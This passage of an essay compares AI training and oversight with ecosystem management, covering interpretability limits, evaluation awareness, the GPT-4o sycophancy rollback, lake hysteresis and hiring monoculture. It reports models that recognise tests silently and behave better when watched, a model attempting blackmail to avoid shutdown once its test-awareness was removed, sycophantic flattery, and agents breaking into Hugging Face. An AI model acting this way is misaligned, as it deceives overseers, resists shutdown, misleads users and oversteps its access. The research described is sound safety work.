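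Gurnee and colleagues describe several limitations of the lens. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they are related. Some lists make no sense, and the readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A harmful habit that training has reinforced often enough might also bypass the activity that the lens reads. The researchers recommend the lens as one monitoring tool and do not claim that it is sufficient.

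In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider field and concluded that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. They imagine analysts who examine 30 percent of a model's computation and report finding no circuit for deception, when one could be in the other 70 percent. Barez and colleagues therefore want every such report to state how much of the model the analysts examined. Their example assumes that this share can be measured, which may be hard in practice.

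Even a careful explanation of the part of a network that researchers examined may turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks had learned group operations, which combine two mathematical objects into a third, as when adding hours on a clock. In 2024, another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete. Language models are far larger than these networks and perform much less clearly defined tasks.

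Barez and colleagues also report problems with prediction in new conditions. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to stop it giving in when a patient disputes sound medical advice. These vectors can work well on examples like those used to make them, but they often work less well on related tasks. The researchers may have mistaken a pattern in their examples for the concept itself.

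Ecologists can test a survey method by using it where they already know an animal is present. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, took a similar approach to find out whether any interpretability method could detect, for a given prompt, that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it. To check the methods' results, they made a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B that adds a section sign (§) to its response when it treats a prompt as a test, but seldom mentions tests in its reasoning.

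The researchers tried three kinds of methods on activations from before the sign appeared. The first kind was linear probes, weighted sums of activations fitted to distinguish two situations, and they tried ten of these. The second was ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, of which they tried 22. The third was activation oracles, copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation in plain language. None consistently did better than chance, although the model relied mostly on conspicuous cues.

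The section sign is an imperfect label. With the main prompt, it appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5 percent of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It almost never appeared on two sets of tasks that required the model to use tools. In one of these sets, it appeared in only 0.4 percent of runs even when the model was told in the prompt that this was an evaluation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tests that resemble real work with tools. The methods may also have been at a disadvantage because they were built on the original model and then applied to the altered one.

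The result is compatible with Gurnee and colleagues' findings that the lens can reveal a hidden thought in particular cases, and that changing what it reveals can change the model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues instead used the lens to sort prompts one by one. A method can detect some real cases and still miss too many to be reliable in a survey.

### A system that can recognise the test

Animals sometimes learn to avoid traps, and ecologists have to allow for this in their population counts. But a forest does not become healthier because a forester is measuring it. A language model may behave better during a test because it recognises the test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

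Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive versions of Claude. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether they had been in a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. Meanwhile, the rate at which the model spontaneously mentioned being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. A developer who tracked only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths, even though the share of tests the model identified when asked had more than tripled.

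Neither measure quite shows a developer whether a model recognised a test while it was working. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model may identify the test only once it is asked, or may recognise it during the work without saying so.

Evaluation awareness also appears in open models smaller than the largest commercial systems, and at least some of it seems to come from early in training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. In checkpoints of the Olmo models, the awareness was already present after pretraining, grew during fine-tuning on example answers, and then stayed about the same.

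It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment on open reasoning models in which similar changes had at most small effects on the models' answers. Other work found that the effect varied in size and direction between models.

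Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of a model's awareness of being tested by removing that awareness from inside the model. In their fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's email. The scenario reveals to the model that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. However, its output called the situation a test in 71 percent of them, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt.

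The researchers then removed the directions for such words from the model's activations and ran the scenario another 180 times. The model called it a test in only 3 percent of these runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180, or 7 percent. Taken alone, 180 runs without blackmail would suggest, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate was below about 1.7 percent.

The experiment shows that recognising the test was one cause of the clean result, though the model still refused in most of the altered runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. The 7 percent is not a forecast of what the model would do in a real office, since no user alters a model's activations in this way.

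More tests of the same kind would not correct this error. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 2 percent of the situations it takes to be real. The developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.2 percent, and running ten times as many tests will only make that wrong estimate look more certain. Extra visits to a pond do help a surveyor, as long as the frogs are sometimes detectable.

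Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In the blackmail scenario, anyone who read the unaltered model's reasoning would usually have known not to trust its good behaviour. This works only while the model writes down what matters, and the figures for the two versions of Opus suggest that it may do so less from one release to the next. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. OpenAI can still read all of Astra's weights, but written reasoning is the part of a model's work that people can follow without a lens or a probe.

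## Resetting, repeating and undoing

A developer who misses a fault before release may still be able to go back to an earlier version of the model. A ranger has no saved copy of a savanna, so this looks like a large difference between training AI systems and managing ecosystems.

The size of this difference depends on what "going back" means. Restoring returns the system to a saved state. Repeating runs an experiment again from the same starting point, usually with one thing changed. Undoing removes the effects the system has already had on the world. Someone who keeps an old draft of a letter can restore it, or rewrite it in two ways and compare the results. But she can't use the draft to undo the letter's effect on someone who has already read it.

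### Why ecosystems are hard to put back

Ecosystem managers often can't reset an ecosystem, repeat an intervention or undo one. Nobody has a full record of a forest, down to the fungi in its soil, or could rebuild the forest from one. Managers can stop whatever caused the damage and wait, but this sometimes fails. The cod off Canada's east coast had collapsed by 1992, and more than twenty years later Holling and Sundstrom reported only a weak sign of recovery, even with fishing banned.

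*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes a case that is harder to undo. Some forests get much of their water from clouds that condense on the leaves. If people cut down the trees, that water is lost, and the land can become too dry for the forest to grow back.

A system shows hysteresis if it stays changed after the cause of the change returns to its earlier level. Ecologists have studied this most closely in shallow lakes. Plants on the bed of a clear lake take up nutrients, hold down the mud and shelter the water fleas that eat algae, which keeps the water clear enough for plants to grow. As more nutrients wash in from the surrounding land, the water may hardly change for years. Then algae take over, the plants lose their light and die, and fish keep the lake cloudy by eating the water fleas and stirring up the mud.

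Scheffer and colleagues give a minimal model of such a lake. With its constants set to simple values, it is

d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *x* + *x*⁸/(1 + *x*⁸)

Here *x* is turbidity (how cloudy the water is), *a* is the inflow of nutrients, and d*x*/d*t* is the rate at which turbidity changes. The term −*x* means the lake loses nutrients faster when it holds more of them. The last term stands for nutrients the lake recycles internally. It is 0.004 when *x* is 0.5, but 0.96 when *x* is 1.5.

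A lake's turbidity *x* stops changing when the inflow *a* equals *x* − *x*⁸/(1 + *x*⁸). For some inflows, a clear state and a turbid state both satisfy this equation, with a tipping point between them. The lake clears if its turbidity is below the tipping point and clouds over if it is above.

| Nutrient inflow *a* | Turbidity if clear | Tipping point | Turbidity if cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | none | no such state |
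| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.57 |
| 0.7 | no such state | none | 1.68 |

If the inflow rises slowly from 0.3, the lake stays clear until the inflow reaches about 0.66, when turbidity jumps from 0.77 to 1.64. If managers then cut the inflow to 0.5, the lake stays turbid, even though it was clear at that level before. It clears only when the inflow drops below about 0.39, which is 41 percent less than the level at which it turned turbid.

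With the same numbers, a lake can lose resilience without looking much worse. Raising the inflow from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a clear lake only slightly cloudier. But if a storm then adds 0.4 to its turbidity, the lake reaches 1.02, which is above the tipping point, and it stays turbid. At the lower inflow, the same storm would have taken it only to 0.90, below the tipping point, and it would have recovered. Something like this probably happened at Lake Apopka in Florida, where a hurricane wiped out the water plants in 1947 after farming had made the lake vulnerable.

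Managers can use the tipping point too. At an inflow of 0.5, anything that briefly pushes turbidity below 1.00 lets the lake finish clearing by itself. Scheffer and colleagues cite whole-lake experiments in which removing most of the fish had this effect, as long as the nutrient level was not too high. At an inflow of 0.7, the lake would cloud over again.

People can restore some lakes, though it may take a long time. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost most of its underwater plants around 1970. They returned only in the 1990s, when the phosphorus concentration was much lower than when they had disappeared.

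Damaged ecosystems may not all behave like this model. Capon (2015) assessed the evidence for multiple stable states in fresh water and found it mainly in studies of shallow temperate lakes. Most studies that used the terms of sudden shifts lacked convincing evidence or suitable data. Few reports described ecosystems recovering after people eased the pressure on them, which could be due to either hysteresis or slow recovery. A manager with a ten-year plan may find it hard to tell the two apart.

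### Policies as experiments

Managers who can't reverse their mistakes have good reason to learn as much as possible from each action. Holling and others developed adaptive management for this purpose in the 1970s. Managers write down rival explanations of how the ecosystem works, choose policies whose results would help them decide between these explanations, monitor what happens, and revise their policies.

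Lee (1999) explains in *Appraising Adaptive Management* why experiments are hard to run in conservation. An experiment needs a clear hypothesis, a way to control for other influences, and repetition. Conservation rarely allows control or repetition, and most natural indicators yield only one data point a year. Managers also tend to act after an unusually bad year, which is usually followed by a more ordinary one regardless of what they do. They may then credit their policy with the improvement, an example of what Lee calls "superstitious learning".

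The best case Lee could find was a declining fishery off northwest Australia. Keith Sainsbury, a government scientist, set out four hypotheses and calculated that one set of experiments could quadruple the expected value of the catch. The results strongly supported one hypothesis and regulators changed the rules, but the process took about ten years.

An experiment on the Bridge River in British Columbia took 26 years. A dam had left more than 3 kilometres of the river dry, and the operator agreed to release some water. Experts disagreed about how much would be best for young salmon and trout, because more water would give the fish more room but might make the habitat worse. *Adaptive Management of Flows in a Regulated River* (Bradford, Korman and Sneep, 2022) reports that the original plan was a series of four-year trials with average releases of 0, 3, 1 and 6 cubic metres per second. The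 trial at 3 lasted eleven years, and the trial at 1 never happened. In 2016, problems with the dam's infrastructure forced the operator to release about 20 cubic metres per second for three years, which the researchers turned into an extra trial.

They found the greatest total weight of young fish at the lowest release, which the experts had thought more likely. The result is useful to the people who run that dam, and Bradford and colleagues believe the experiment is the most extensive of its kind. But each flow was tested in different years, so anything else that changed between those years could have affected the result. The researchers also changed the seasonal pattern of flow after the first release, because they feared that warmer water in autumn and winter was harming Chinook salmon. When the operator went back to a release of 6 in 2019, the river had just been through three years of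 very high summer flows, so the starting point was different.

Few projects get that far. *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* covers more than 100 attempts, most of which never ran an experimental programme. Walters (2007), who wrote it and helped develop the method, blames a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of planning. A later review, *Adaptive management of biological systems*, started from 1,336 articles. Only 61 claimed to put the method into practice. They described 54 projects, 13 of which were supported by published monitoring data.

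Adaptive management can last where an institution commits to it. In South Africa's Kruger National Park, managers used to cull animals, build dams and burn on a schedule to hold the park in what they took to be its stable state. In 1997 they adopted shared objectives and began to set upper and lower limits for ecological indicators. When an indicator reaches a limit, managers act or study it further. Roux, Kingsford and Cockburn (2025), in *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning*, describe more than 25 years of this approach and its spread to Australia. They took part in it, so their account is sympathetic, but even they call working examples of adaptive management extremely rare.

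### What a saved copy makes possible

A checkpoint restores every weight in a model exactly, so a team can change a later stage of training without repeating the earlier ones. To try a different kind of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on Olmo 3, for example, a team could start from the last checkpoint before fine-tuning and repeat only the final nine days. If every day of training cost the same, the team would spend about $440,000 instead of the full $2.75 million.

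Smaller experiments cost far less. An hour on one of the chips that trained Olmo 3 works out to about $2. At that price, the half-hour training runs that Anthropic's automated researchers used to repair known failures would cost about $1 each, not counting the agents.

Developers can easily repeat training runs, so they can separate causes in a way that ecologists seldom can. An ablation experiment removes one ingredient and leaves the rest alone. When researchers fine-tuned a model with and without the directions for its misaligned character, they used the same starting weights and data, so the difference in behaviour had to come from the removal or from chance. They could check for chance by running each version several times with the training examples in a different order each time.

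If Macquarie Island had been a small AI model, researchers could have run it four times, with both the cats and the virus, with neither, and with each alone. Comparing the runs would have done much to show whether the rabbits multiplied because the cats were gone or because the virus was.

Testing every combination of two changes to a training recipe takes four runs, and each additional change doubles that number. Ten changes require 1,024 runs. Repeating the last nine days of Olmo 3's training that many times would cost about $450 million, and the leading commercial models are larger. Developers therefore test most changes separately or on small models, and may not see how the changes interact in the full-sized model.

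A saved copy is also useful only if it was made before the fault appeared. Researchers found that the Olmo models had an awareness of being tested, which was already there after pretraining. Going back to that checkpoint would remove only what fine-tuning had added to this awareness. To remove the rest, a developer would have to change pretraining and pay for most of the training again.

### The withdrawals of GPT-4o

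OpenAI has withdrawn versions of GPT-4o from ChatGPT several times, with quite different results. The first time, it was replacing a bad update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

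The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main reward subtracts 3 points for a flattering answer and two new signals each add 2. The answer still scores −1 with either signal alone, but it scores +1 with both, so training then encourages flattery.

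Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead.

The rollback restored the earlier model more fully than any park service could restore an ecosystem, but it could not undo decisions people had already made on the withdrawn model's advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI didn't say how many of them acted on the advice, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the lasting harm was large or trivial.

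In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company soon brought the model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). According to OpenAI (2026), some of these subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. In April the company had been free to swap one version for another within a day, but by August people's habits and attachments had made it difficult to withdraw a model, which slightly resembles the lock-in path in resource management.

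The second removal lasted. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Shortly before that date, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people trying to make their own substitutes.

The 0.1 percent figure suggests that nearly everyone adapted within six months, whereas a lake can stay turbid for decades. The figure may understate how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. Even 0.1 percent of an audience that size could be several hundred thousand people.

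Even retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT didn't destroy the model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business customers could use it inside their custom chatbots until 3 April, and outside developers could still reach it through the company's programming interface. OpenAI could presumably have put it back in ChatGPT at any time.

The model's influence continued after its removal, however. OpenAI says that what it learned from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Text that GPT-4o wrote also remains on the web and may end up in later models' training data.

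### Copies and actions out of reach

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because the weights sat on servers under its control. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a cheap memory stick, and every copy works as well as the original. The developer can delete the download page and publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone install the correction or delete the old file. Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator, Roetzer, as saying that nobody could have rolled back the sycophantic update if the model had been open source.

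One remaining copy of a model's weights is enough to make any number of others, much as a few surviving rabbits could have repopulated Macquarie Island. A complete search of the island was possible because the area was bounded and one authority managed it, but nobody can search every private computer. People who hold the weights can also fine-tune them, and their altered versions spread in the same way.

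A developer can't take back weights it has published, but this permanence has advantages too. People who grow attached to an open model can keep it whatever its developer decides. Open weights and checkpoints also let independent researchers repeat one another's experiments, as the studies of the Olmo models show.

An agent's actions raise a separate problem because their effects can outlast the agent, even when the developer controls every copy of the weights. Shutting down an agent prevents further actions, but it can't take back an email that somebody has read or a password that the agent has posted publicly. For example, stopping the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 could not undo the break-in.

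How much of an agent's work people can undo depends partly on the tools they give it. Software can keep old versions of every file an agent edits, delay its payments for a day, or hold its messages until a person approves them. These measures let people reverse actions that would otherwise be permanent, though they slow the work down. They work best inside an organisation's own systems, because once an action reaches someone outside, reversing it depends on that person.

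Being able to restore and repeat sets AI training apart from managing ecosystems most clearly before a model is released. A developer who trains away something valuable can return to a checkpoint that still has it, while a rancher who had lost the hardy grasses had usually lost the soil as well. After release, the developer can still reset the weights of a hosted model, but that does little to protect the people and computer systems the model has already affected. Publishing the weights removes most of the remaining difference.

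How well a fault can be undone depends largely on how soon someone notices it. OpenAI caught the sycophantic update within days because the flattery was conspicuous. The Saxon foresters did not see what was wrong with their first crop of spruce until they grew a second. A subtler change in a model's advice could go unnoticed for months while people built habits and businesses around it. Restoring the old checkpoint would then bring back a model that fitted their lives less well than it did before the change.

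## Whether stronger control answers the ecological warning

Developers can adjust every weight in a model, save copies and repeat experiments, while a park service has much less control over an ecosystem. But this control addresses only one of the two versions of the ecological warning.

The weak-lever version goes like this:

1. Managers fail to control ecosystems because they can change only a few things and can't foresee the effects.
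2. AI developers are in much the same position.
3. So developers will probably fail too.

The lost-variation version comes from Holling and Meffe:

1. Managers who hold one output steady remove variation from the rest of the system.
2. The system needs some of that variation to absorb shocks.
3. So the better the control works, the more fragile the system becomes.
4. Developers hold chosen outputs steady more completely than any forester could, so their systems should become more fragile still.

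Macquarie Island fits the weak-lever version, since the managers there could not secure the virus they relied on or agree afterwards on what had happened. For a model in training, the second step is mostly false, because developers can often correct a failure quickly once they can measure it. The main exception is behaviour that the training data do not determine, where developers can be as surprised as any ecosystem manager.

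None of this answers the lost-variation version of the warning. A rancher who could decide exactly what every cow ate might have evened out the grazing more thoroughly and lost the hardy grasses sooner. Applying this version to AI, though, requires showing that training removes variation and that something depends on what it removes.

Cox points out that James Scott's account of such failures depends less on shocks than Holling and Meffe's does. In Scott's view, a formal plan depends on informal processes that it cannot create, so suppressing them causes decline even without a shock. Researchers have looked for both kinds of harm in AI.

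### Does training narrow what models write?

There is a simple reason to expect it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for high-scoring answers and penalise it for drifting from its earlier version. If the training works perfectly, the result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Suppose a model gives each of two equally good answers half the time, but the program that scores them rates one a single point higher. With β at 0.4, the odds become e^2.5 to 1, or about 12 to 1, so the model now gives the favoured answer 92 percent of the time. With equal scores, both answers would have stayed at 50 percent.

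Scoring programs probably do make such distinctions. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers to open-ended questions. Scores from reward models, which developers use to grade answers in training, matched these ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Some of that drop is expected, since correlations weaken when the answers differ less in quality.

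The main part of their study measured how similar the answers were. They took 100 open-ended questions from real users, collected 50 answers to each from every model, and reported on 25 models in detail. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then scored the similarity of the lists, with 1 meaning that two lists point in the same direction. Randomly paired answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

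That last comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed many of the original answers by comparing pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, since pairs above 0.8 were two to three times as common as this harder comparison would predict.

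Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the study's best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, rivers and weavers. Of the answers Schaeffer's team relabelled, 90 percent used a river, about 3 percent used weaving, and the rest were spread across many other images. These answers are even more concentrated than two equal clusters would be, but "time" was also among the least varied of the twelve topics the team tested.

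Nobody knows how this compares with people, who have also described time as a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer's team collected human answers to three questions but did not use them, because it suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Neither study compared models before and after a stage of training, so neither can show what caused the similarity. But Schaeffer's team cites Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores reflect people's preferences, made a model's output less varied than fine-tuning on example answers did. Training probably narrows what models write, though by less than the first reports suggested.

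Some of the variation also remains after training. When Schaeffer's team asked for a metaphor from a poet who avoids clichés, or told the model to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the classifiable answers to about 35 percent. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and nobody checked the quality of the metaphors. Still, this partial recovery required only a change of prompt, and a rancher has no equivalent way to bring back lost hardy grasses.

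Within a single model, the clearest need for variation is in reinforcement learning, because a reward can strengthen only what the model still tries. If a better method turns up in one attempt in 100, the model will almost certainly find it in 1,000 attempts. If earlier training has made the method a hundred times rarer, the chance drops to about 10 percent. A developer who notices the problem can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but a method that the model never tries does not affect the scores.

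### Many firms with similar models

The case for the lost-variation version of the warning is stronger when many people rely on similar models. Cox lists hiring, where employers have to decide what to measure in an applicant, among the everyday settings where he thinks the theory of command and control may apply. Researchers looking for this loss of variation have studied hiring more than any other use of AI.

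The use of one algorithm by many decision-makers is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields of a single crop that one disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either has its own staff rank the candidates or buys a more accurate ranking from a vendor, who sells the same one to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

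A small case shows what can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. When people rank them, each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. For the algorithm, each such pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.46, so it puts the best candidate first 60 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for people. The expected value of each firm's hire is then:

| Ranking methods | Firm A | Firm B |
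|---|---|---|
| Both use people | 2.241 | 2.241 |
| A uses the algorithm, B uses people | 2.277 | 2.229 |
| Both use the algorithm | 2.236 | 2.236 |

Each of two competing firms gains by buying a hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, but they end up slightly worse off when both buy it than when neither does. This is because the second firm to hire must use the same ranking, mistakes included, while a new ranking by other people might have caught one of those mistakes. Their combined result is best when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses people to rank candidates.

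The loss here is about a quarter of one percent, but Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied how large such losses can get. They generalised the model to any number of firms and sources of advice, and proved that when no firm can gain by switching its source, the firms together get at least half of the best possible value. They call this reassuring, and perhaps it is for a worst case. But the proof assumes that every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. If a source is badly biased, the guarantee weakens and can disappear. The guarantee also covers only the value to firms, not what happens to the people they turn down.

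The danger for those people is that every employer rejects them for the same reason. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three systems each fail 10 percent of people independently, all three will fail 0.1 percent. If the real figure is 1 percent, the ratio is 10. In tests on three datasets, systems that shared training data reliably had higher ratios. Results for systems built on a shared model were mixed and depended on how the researchers had adapted the model to each task.

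Companies that buy from different developers may not escape this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. Some agreement above 33 percent is expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, models' errors will become less diverse as the models improve.

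Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with up to 20 firms, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75 percent would get none.

Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and competent employers would agree about them too. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) comes closer to separating good judgement from shared bias. The researchers tested two versions of ten open models: a base version, which had only been pretrained, and a post-trained version, which had also been through the later stages of training. Each model saw a vacancy and two applicants and chose one to interview. The researchers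 then changed one applicant's name and graduation date to signal a different race, sex or age. Each model made 121,600 choices across 76 occupations.

Post-trained models agreed with one another much more than base models did, and the share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. Much of the new agreement probably came from better judgement, because post-trained models gave more weight to skills and qualifications. But they were also 3.6 percent less likely to choose older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models. Bone and colleagues used checkpoints of the Olmo models to trace the age bias to fine-tuning on example answers, which was also the stage that most improved the models' choice of qualified applicants.

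This is the best evidence that the lost-variation version applies to AI, because it compares models before and after training and identifies a loss that matters. Employers are also biased, but unevenly. Bommasani's team cites a study in which 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in decisions about interviews. An applicant turned away by a prejudiced manager could therefore try a less biased firm. If most firms adopt models with the same slight bias, the applicant may have no such firm to try. The evidence from the models has limits. They had 14 to 35 billion weights, the applicants were synthetic, and base models follow instructions poorly, so some of their disagreement may have been noise, which a labour market can lose without harm.

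Forecasting provides weaker evidence on the subject. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who picked their probabilities at random would score 0.75 on this measure if half the events happened. The correlation alone is therefore very little evidence of whether the models think alike.

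### When uniformity is useful

Ecologists value variation because organisms depend on it to survive, but a tool doesn't need it. A pharmacist, for example, wants a dose calculator to always give the same answer for the same inputs. Much of the variation that training removes from a model is also unwanted, including false statements, abuse and answers that ignore the question.

Uniformity can make people safer. Suppose ten models each fail to refuse a dangerous request 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, someone who tries all ten has a 9.6 percent chance of getting help. If they all fail on the same requests, the chance is only 1 percent. But uniformity can hurt job applicants. If ten firms each wrongly reject 30 percent of good applicants, independent mistakes would almost never lead all ten to reject the same person, but identical mistakes would shut out 30 percent. Whether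 variation is worth keeping depends on whether one correct decision is enough to help someone or one mistake is enough to cause harm.

Checking models' work also requires variation among the models. Developers often use one model to grade another, and Kim and colleagues found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. The graders overrated models from their own company even more. Developers who want models to supervise one another should therefore worry about shared errors, even where they are happy for the models to behave alike.

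Cox's point about the Endangered Species Act, that pursuing one goal can protect others, often holds in training too. A model needs wide knowledge to answer a wide range of questions well, so a developer who tests only the answers will also protect much that nobody listed as a goal. But this protects only what the measured goal depends on. Choosing qualified applicants evidently did not depend on treating older ones fairly, so fine-tuning could improve selection while making it less fair to older applicants.

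### Infeasible or wrong

Some people who object to controlling nature would object even if the control worked perfectly. The peasants around the Saxon forests lost grazing and medicines while the first crop of spruce was still succeeding, so they had a grievance whether or not the second crop failed.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up this kind of objection in *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, a 2024 series of essays. *On Green* considers the attitude that leads people to respect a forest and leave it alone. Carlsmith thinks something is left out if this is explained only as caution by people who lack the understanding or power to improve the forest. In *On Attunement*, he describes a receptive way of paying attention to the world that helps people find out what matters in it. Someone interested only in steering the world towards goals already fixed could miss what matters,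 however well they steered.

Better knowledge and stronger control would remove the reason to respect a forest only if that respect were nothing more than caution. The same is true of AI. The power of gradient descent is good evidence that developers can control a model, but not that they are entitled to.

The possible objections to controlling a model depend partly on whether it has interests of its own, which nobody has settled. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously and begins his series of essays with a plea for gentleness towards AI systems. He also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who spent summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska until one killed him. Treadwell's gentleness did not make the bears safe. Carlsmith worries about AI systems that people fail to control, and his essays do not argue for leaving AI systems alone.

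The comparison with wild things is also incomplete, because a forest exists before anyone manages it, but when pretraining begins there is nobody whose wishes the developer could override. This difference is less clear in fine-tuning, because the model already has dispositions by then.

Another objection applies even if the model has no interests. Carlsmith devotes one essay to C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, which warned that what people call power over nature is often the power of some people over others. A company that can set precisely how a model talks about politics or religion has some influence over everyone who consults it. Stronger control increases that influence, so it makes this ethical problem worse even if it works exactly as the company intends.

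### Why the opposite of control does not follow

Cox rejects the inference that if centralised control with narrow goals fails, private, decentralised management with more varied goals and less control should succeed. He calls this an inverse theory. The corresponding conclusion about AI would be that developers should train their models less, or that many independent groups should build them with no central direction. Cox objects that a large timber company simplifies a forest to suit its accounts just as a state does, and that every manager has to simplify, because an agency that tried to measure everything would run out of money before it could act. He also notes the irony that central governments often promote decentralised schemes, using neat, untested stories.

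The AI evidence supports him. Independent, competing companies build today's models, yet their more accurate models make increasingly similar mistakes. Decentralisation on its own has not produced the diversity that the inverse theory predicts. Training models less is not a good general remedy either, because the base models that shut out fewer applicants were also worse at recognising good ones. Employers who want to keep some variation could do so more directly, for instance by having people rank a share of the applicants independently. In the small hiring example, that arrangement gave the best total result, but it required one firm to give up an algorithm that would have served it better.

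## When a population of AI agents behaves like an ecosystem

Gradient descent, checkpoints and interpretability all work on a model's weights. A population of agents can change a great deal while the weights stay fixed, because its behaviour also depends on how many agents are running, what they write to one another and which resources they must share. Ecological models can describe such populations, but only under certain conditions.

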